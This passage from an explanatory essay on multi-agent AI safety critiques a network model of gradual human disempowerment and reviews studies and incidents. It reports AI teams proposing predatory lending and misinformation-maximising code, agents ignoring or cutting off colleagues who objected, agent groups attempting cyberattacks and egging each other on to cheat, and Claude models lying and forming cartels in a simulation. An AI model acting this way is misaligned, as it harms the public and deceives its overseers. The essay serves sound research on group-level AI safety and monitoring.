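In the example, links within each group have strength 1, and two links of strength 0.1 join the humans to the AIs. The disagreement between the four humans and the four AIs is the slowest to fade, so the divide can be found mathematically without labelling the traders. The post gives λ₂ as 0.19.

That figure is too high for two links. If each human has the value +1 and each AI has the value −1, the squared difference across each weak link is 4. Multiplying by the link's strength of 0.1 gives 0.4 per link, or 0.8 for both. Dividing by the sum of the squared values, 8, gives 0.1. λ₂ is the smallest such ratio for any values that sum to zero, so it cannot exceed 0.1. Four weak links would give about 0.2. The corrected figure implies a worse bottleneck, with prices taking about 20 times as long to settle between the groups as within them, rather than the 10 times stated in the post.

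A larger problem is that the model contradicts the post's conclusion about disempowerment. The post suggests that if AIs agree among themselves faster than humans do, the humans will end up following prices the AIs have already set. But each link in the model moves two traders' prices toward each other by equal amounts, so the average price never changes. If the humans start at $100 and the AIs at $110, everyone finishes at $105, even if the AIs' links to each other are a hundred times stronger.

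The AIs have more influence only if the humans respond to them more strongly than they respond to the humans. If the humans as a group respond four times as strongly, the price settles at (100 + 4 × 110)/5, or $108. Speed may still matter in real markets, because a fast trader can buy before slower ones react, but this model doesn't include purchases. An observer trying to detect lost influence would do better to measure who listens to whom than how quickly each group agrees.

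The formula for voting has a similar fault. It makes the effect of changing one voter's preference by ε proportional to ε/λ₂, so a tiny change could flip a divided electorate. Under the averaging equation, changing one of *n* voters moves the final shared view by ε/*n* whatever λ₂ is. The formula fits sustained pressure better. If a campaign keeps pushing two blocs apart at a rate of 0.01, the gap between them settles at 0.01/λ₂, which is 0.1 when λ₂ is 0.1 and 0.01 when λ₂ is 1. This gives a useful but different prediction, that weakly connected electorates would be easier to polarise. The post concedes that voting is its least developed case and that each voting rule may need its own analysis.

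### Beliefs that resist change

Simple averaging has another unrealistic feature, which is that in any connected network everyone agrees in the end. Hallgren (2026), in *A Spectral Model of Collective Active Inference*, adds a second force that pulls each agent back towards its prior belief:

d*c*ᵢ/d*t* = −αᵢ × the sum over *j* of *w*ᵢⱼ(*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ) − βᵢ(*c*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ,prior).

Here *c*ᵢ is agent *i*'s belief, αᵢ is its openness to others and βᵢ is its attachment to what it believed before. If all agents have the same α and β, the fraction of a disagreement that remains is β/(β + αλ), where λ is the eigenvalue for that disagreement.

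In the corrected eight-trader market, λ₂ is about 0.1. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, about half the original disagreement between humans and AIs lasts indefinitely, so the humans settle near $102.50 and the AIs near $107.50. Within each group, where λ is about 2, only 5% of the original disagreement remains. This is an echo chamber, with near agreement inside each group and a lasting gap between them. If β falls to 0.01, just 9% of the gap between the groups remains. The result depends as much on β as on the network, so anyone using the model to predict a real market would have to measure how stubborn its traders are.

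The model also assumes that the network stays fixed, that nothing happens by chance and that everyone's beliefs fit a common numerical scale. People drop contacts they disagree with, which could widen the gap beyond what the model predicts.

Hallgren's warning that his drafts are overconfident applies here. He says small eigenvalues in the simple averaging model mark disagreements that can persist, but in that model those disagreements do fade, though slowly. The draft's picture of a ring of six agents lists eigenvalues of 0.38, 1.38 and 2.0 after the zero, but a ring with links of strength 1 has 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4. These errors are easy to fix, but they suggest that the 85–90% probability attached to the claims in *Spectral Signatures of Gradual Disempowerment*, which a human author co-wrote with Claude Opus, is too high.

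### Using the measures on real networks

The best real-world support in that post comes from research on the US Congress. Network scientists recovered the party blocs from voting records without being told each member's party. Others found that voting after the 104th Senate, which sat in the mid-1990s, split almost entirely along one line. The studies show that the methods can find a political divide, but this divide was already well known, and no AI was involved.

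For mixed groups of people and AIs, the post recommends tracking three quantities:

- how often the shortest routes between parts of a network, such as a market and a legislature, pass through humans or AIs;
- the spectral gap among the AIs divided by the gap among the humans (four AIs who all watch each other have a gap of 4 and four humans in a ring have 2, so the ratio is 2);
- whether the network's main divide runs between humans and AIs.

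Equilibria Network treats healthy values of all three as necessary but not sufficient for human agency. For example, a voter whose opinions come entirely from AI-selected news still counts as influencing the election. The last item does not seem necessary either, since a country that kept AIs away from its voters to protect human control would create a sharp divide between humans and AIs.

The paper acknowledges a deeper limit, which is that averaging doesn't describe agents who plan, form coalitions or anticipate what others will do, the behaviours that matter most for safety. The two obedient AIs in the first section race because each works out its best reply, and averaging wouldn't reproduce that.

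Readers on LessWrong were encouraging. One asked why economists, network scientists and political scientists use different mathematics if their subjects share a structure. Hallgren guessed that each field assumes a different kind of agent, such as one that acts strategically or one that just learns from its neighbours. The same reader proposed building networks that can sustain many factions, so that no single agent could persuade everyone. Hallgren replied that much of his research concerns institutions that resist this kind of capture.

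Another reader wanted to see the measures tested on well-understood history, such as trade between blocs before and after sanctions, or the movement of staff and money between film and digital photography companies. The reply was that cases of disempowerment with both good records and good numbers are hard to find, so the plan was to track the measures in simulated environments first. The sanctions test would still be worth running. It involves no disempowerment by AI, but historians know roughly when influence shifted, so researchers could check whether the measures changed at the right time.

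## What experiments and incidents with groups of AIs add

Equilibria Network designed its own voting simulation, so work by other people is a fairer test of Hallgren's claim that a group can be unsafe even when each member looks safe. The researchers in this section don't say they are answering him, but Equilibria Network cites two of their studies, one of polarisation among AIs and one of automatically designed groups, to support its plans.

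### The same tasks for one AI and for a team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a group based mostly at Anthropic, ran the most direct test in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 tasks both to a single AI and to a team of AIs running on the same model. In ten of the tasks, a client asks a consultancy for a business plan. Each of these ten is based on a case in which a US federal agency accused a company of breaking the law, so the researchers knew that a profitable but harmful answer existed. The team's managers, specialists and interns email each other. The single AI gets a list of the same roles and simulates their discussion, which makes it less likely that role-playing alone explains any difference.

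An AI judge then scored each plan for business value and for "ethics", using a rubric based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The ethics score therefore measures whether a model still follows its developer's rules when it works in a team.

In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. The single AI, Claude Opus 4.1, refused to target the most profitable customers because that would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in poor postcodes, selling them 18-month loans that refinance automatically, and presenting the scheme to regulators as wider access to credit. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single AI scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

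The other two tasks are programming jobs, which the researchers could score by running the finished code. One is a news recommender that gets more views if it promotes false stories. The other is a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. A quarter of the patients have sepsis, and treating a patient costs about eight times as much as sending one home. If sending a patient home costs 1, treating everyone with sepsis and no one else costs 2.75 per patient on average. A program can only get below that by missing cases. The teams wrote most of the programs with the lowest patient costs, and those programs also missed the most sepsis cases.

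Across the tasks, teams of Opus 4.1 did better on business and worse on ethics than single AIs. Part of the ethics gap arises because single AIs refuse more often and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. On the AI judge's original scale of 1 to 7, the single AI led by 2.92 points, and by 2.27 after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. They also had people rate 74 of the plans without telling them where each came from. People also rated the teams lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for the single AIs, but this gap of 0.34 was smaller than the AI judge's 0.43, so the judge probably exaggerates the difference.

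### Why the teams behaved worse

The transcripts suggest two causes. The first is the division of labour: an agent that only searches the web or projects revenue tends to ignore whether the plan is harmful, while a single AI sees the whole problem. The second is that objections didn't spread. When some agents raised ethical concerns by email, their colleagues ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to those agents. In one software run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and the agent reviewing it approved the proposal despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself.

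If a group carries on without the members who object, its behaviour can change a great deal even though no member has changed. Suppose each of eight agents independently refuses a dubious job 60% of the time, and the others go ahead without it. The group then drops the job only if all eight refuse, which happens less than 2% of the time. Copies of one model won't refuse independently, so the real drop in the refusal rate would be smaller. This is close to what Critch meant by a robust agent-agnostic process, since the plan goes ahead whichever agents object.

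The first cause is less clearly about groups, because a single AI asked only for revenue projections might also ignore the harm. Shen and colleagues didn't separate the effect of having several agents from the effect of giving each one a narrow job. A developer who wants safer teams needs to know which effect is responsible, because repeating the ethical constraint in every agent's instructions might fix a problem caused by narrow jobs but do little about one caused by having several agents.

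### What a better model changed

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows the single AI's lead in ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |

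In the first two settings, a better model nearly removed the problem with no change to the organisation. This is the study's strongest evidence for putting single-agent alignment first. The teams' business advantage in the consultancy also fell, from 0.550 to 0.062, which suggests that much of their effectiveness came from proposing things a single AI would not.

In the news task, the newer model raised the ethics scores of single AIs and teams by the same 0.213, so the gap between them did not change. Hallgren's claim holds here, because testing one copy would still overestimate the team's score. But upgrading the model helped more than breaking up the team would have, since a team of the newer model scored about 0.07 higher than a single copy of the older one.

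Not every model showed the gap, either. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large one, but GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. Teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format and did worse at business than a single copy. The researchers claim only that there are realistic cases where a model follows its rules when it works alone but breaks them in a team. They also chose tasks where profit and ethics conflict, so the results can't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

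One experiment gives some evidence against Hallgren's view that the shape of a network matters. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with flat, hierarchical or hub-based structures. The structure made little difference, while the share of agents told to ignore ethics mattered much more. But every consultancy relied on email and a shared business goal. It would be more useful to compare them with an organisation in which one agent can veto the plan, or in which no agent can drop another from the conversation.

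### Groups that a program designed

If structure matters, a search over many structures should find some that are much safer than others. Rosser and Foerster (2025) ran such a search in *AgentBreeder*. They started with seven hand-written "scaffolds", programs that arrange several calls to a language model, for example so that copies of the model debate an answer. Another model then wrote ten new scaffolds per generation by altering one or combining two, and the best performers became the parents of the next generation.

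Rosser and Foerster scored each scaffold on ordinary questions and on its resistance to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. When the search rewarded both, the scaffolds chosen in the three runs gave safe responses 86.0%, 84.4% and 49.2% of the time, compared with 40.8% for the best starting scaffold. The average relative improvement was 79.4%. Another scaffold in the third run scored 95.2%, but largely by refusing to answer, and its score on a helpfulness test fell to about 50%.

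Equilibria Network summarises this work as showing that some arrangements become less safe than their parts and others more robust. The evidence that some become more robust is much stronger. When the search rewarded harmful answers instead, its worst scaffold gave them 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the most harmful starting scaffold. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The most capable scaffold from the same search gave harmful answers 26.0% of the time.

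One of the hand-written designs, which assigns roles to the copies, also gave very different results in the two experiments. It was safe 18.0% of the time in the first and about 54% of the time in the second, judging by its harm score of 46.4%. The other six designs each gave roughly the same results in both. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the role design's low score is poor evidence that roles make a model less safe.

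When Rosser and Foerster rewarded capability alone, safety changed little. Tuning a group of AIs for performance may therefore not make it more dangerous by accident, at least on this kind of test. The test is narrow, since the copies answer one question together and have no separate owners or interests.

### A thousand agents arguing about politics

Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, studied something closer to Hallgren's networks. They gave 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents opinions on a five-point scale from left to right. In each round, an agent wrote down reasons for its view, picked another agent and tried to persuade it. Agents then updated their opinions and could drop contacts. The neutral share fell from 40% at the start to 22.5% on party loyalty, 5.1% on banning abortion and 0.4% on gun control.

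The model's own bias explained part of this. When two right-leaning agents talked only to each other, one occasionally moved to the left, but agents in left-leaning pairs didn't move to the right. When Piao and colleagues made the agents check that what they said matched their opinions, the two camps became about equal in size, but the agents still polarised. When the researchers replaced the agents' self-chosen contacts with a random or fixed network, one camp took over. The structure of the network determined whether the group split or agreed, which is the kind of effect Hallgren expects.

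The result is also evidence against the equations he uses. In a model where agents average their neighbours' opinions, a population centred on neutral should move closer to neutral, but these agents moved away from it. A more realistic model would need agents that choose their contacts and sometimes react against what they hear.

Piao and colleagues also tried to reverse the split. Telling agents to be open-minded reduced polarisation by 11.8%, and adding influential neutral voices reduced it by 8.8%. Changing who talked to whom had less effect. The researchers conclude that intervening on individuals may be more effective once a network has hardened, though adding a neutral voice that everyone hears seems closer to public broadcasting than to changing an individual. None of the agents was unsafe in the usual sense, and it is uncertain how closely they resemble people.

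### Predicting a crowd from one copy

Hallgren thinks that groups have thresholds of ability that nobody can see in a single copy. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found thresholds in a much simpler setting. Agents meet in pairs, each chooses one of two words, and they score points if their choices match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. The whole population usually agrees on one word, although nothing rewards it for doing so.

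A group may settle on a different word from the one its members first preferred. Copies of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, individually favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Four models had nearly the same individual preferences between "her" and "his", yet groups chose "her" with two of the models and "his" with the other two. As groups grew, the winning word became certain, which took only two agents in one case and about 10,000 in another.

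These experiments show that a group can reverse its members' first preference. Flint and colleagues stress that this isn't misalignment with human values, since either word would be acceptable.

Their method also qualifies Hallgren's point. For the largest simulations, they recorded how one copy responds to every possible memory and used those responses to calculate what a group of copies would do, without running the model each time. The predictions closely matched real groups. With two words and five remembered meetings, there are only 1,365 possible memories. So tests of a single copy can predict a group if they cover every situation the group will create and the tester knows the rules of interaction. Agents that exchange emails and code can create far too many situations to test this way, so running the group may be the only practical test.

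### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

Between November 2025 and August 2026, AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed three cases in which groups of AI agents carried out or attempted real cyberattacks. Two happened during tests of the models, and human hackers directed the third. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, William Anderson concludes that safety often fails to carry over from members to the group. A group may lack a good property that each member has, such as accepting correction, and may have a dangerous ability that no member has.

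The case with human hackers fits Hallgren's claim best. Each agent's share of the work looked harmless, so checks on individual agents missed the harm. In one of the test cases, agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. But Anderson points out that those agents probably found each other because they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its usual monitoring for the tests and used models that were less likely to refuse. The test case shows agents making each other worse, but it is weaker evidence that meeting made safe agents unsafe.

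Anderson's warning about simultaneous failures is easier to defend. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model and each has a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten copies misbehave each day and almost never more than twenty. If something in their shared surroundings triggers them all, no copies misbehave on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 misbehave on the remaining day. Testing one copy would show the same 1% rate in both cases. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring a group with a different AI model, preferably one from a different family.

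Other evidence in the essay is mixed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which agents with conflicting instructions for the same code often tried to stop each other. In another experiment, agents working together found about as many software flaws as agents working separately, once the researchers adjusted for how much text each had processed. Anderson also describes Claude models that lied and formed cartels in a simulated business competition. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic dropped certain parts of their training, so here too the remedy was to change the individual model.

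### Whether groups need their own research

After the OpenAI incident, a LessWrong post accused both the company and the forum's readers of a "monolith fixation", meaning that they plan for one dangerous AI and treat groups as a side issue. Its author notes that researchers had already published warnings about this kind of coordination, and that OpenAI didn't add suitable monitoring even after first noticing it. The post is persuasive about OpenAI, but its case against the forum is weaker, because the author doesn't count posts and admits that some of the analyses criticised did describe the incident as a failure of many agents. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, similarly argues that aligned agents sharing a limited resource can still produce unsafe results.

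The essay *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* counts against Hallgren's case. It answers a tweet claiming that a very capable AI would have to solve alignment in order to coordinate its many helpers. The essay replies that two problems would remain: how to shape what a new mind wants, and how to oversee a mind more capable than oneself. An AI that delegates to copies of itself faces neither, because the copies are no smarter than it is. AIs from different makers could coordinate through reputation, contracts or proofs of what code each one runs. The essay concedes that some of these tools may help with alignment, and that an AI building a smarter successor would face the original problem again.

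This is right, and in the consultancy experiment the teams did coordinate well enough to produce better business plans while following their rules less closely. But the point doesn't count against Hallgren, who wants research on groups in addition to research on single systems and has not said that the first would make the second unnecessary. The essay also places too much confidence in ordinary oversight as a way to handle copies. The software team's reviewer was as capable as the agent it reviewed and still approved the bad proposal.

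Christiano raised a closer objection in the comments on Critch's 2021 post. He agreed that better cooperation would help with almost any danger. But he thought Critch's stories of runaway companies would mostly end well if each AI really served its owner, since the owners in those stories eventually lose everything. He also expected coordination among reasonably aligned AIs to resemble coordination among people. On that view, improving existing institutions is generally worth more than new technical research on groups of AIs.

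Critch replied that companies will deploy AI once it is reliable enough to give them an advantage over competitors, without waiting for it to be safe for the world, and that competition will then gradually weaken human control. He agreed with part of Christiano's point about institutions, but thought technical inventions, such as contracts that run automatically on a blockchain, could also change how people cooperate. He summed up the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, which requires skill at both cooperation and alignment. By then Christiano thought they broadly agreed, and they left open how alignment affects when AI is deployed.

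Changing the two-firm game shows what each side gets right. Suppose that when both firms race, both are ruined and get 0 instead of 2. An obedient AI that expects its rival to race will now take care, because 1 is better than 0. This supports Christiano, since serving the owner well now includes avoiding ruin. But each firm would still like to be the only one racing. If neither can predict what the other will do, in the symmetric equilibrium each races half the time, and both are ruined in a quarter of cases. Obedience makes ruin less likely, but the firms still need some way to agree.

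Christiano's objection applies more to Hallgren's technical programme, such as new mathematics for networks of agents, than to his interest in testing democracies and markets, which Christiano might well count as work on institutions. How far it applies depends on whether groups of AIs fail in the same ways as groups of people. Shen and colleagues think the failures of their AI teams resemble those of human organisations, where everyone assumes that ethics is somebody else's job. Giving the same 12 tasks to teams of people would be a good test. If people also stopped emailing the colleague who objected, companies could start with their existing protections for whistleblowers.
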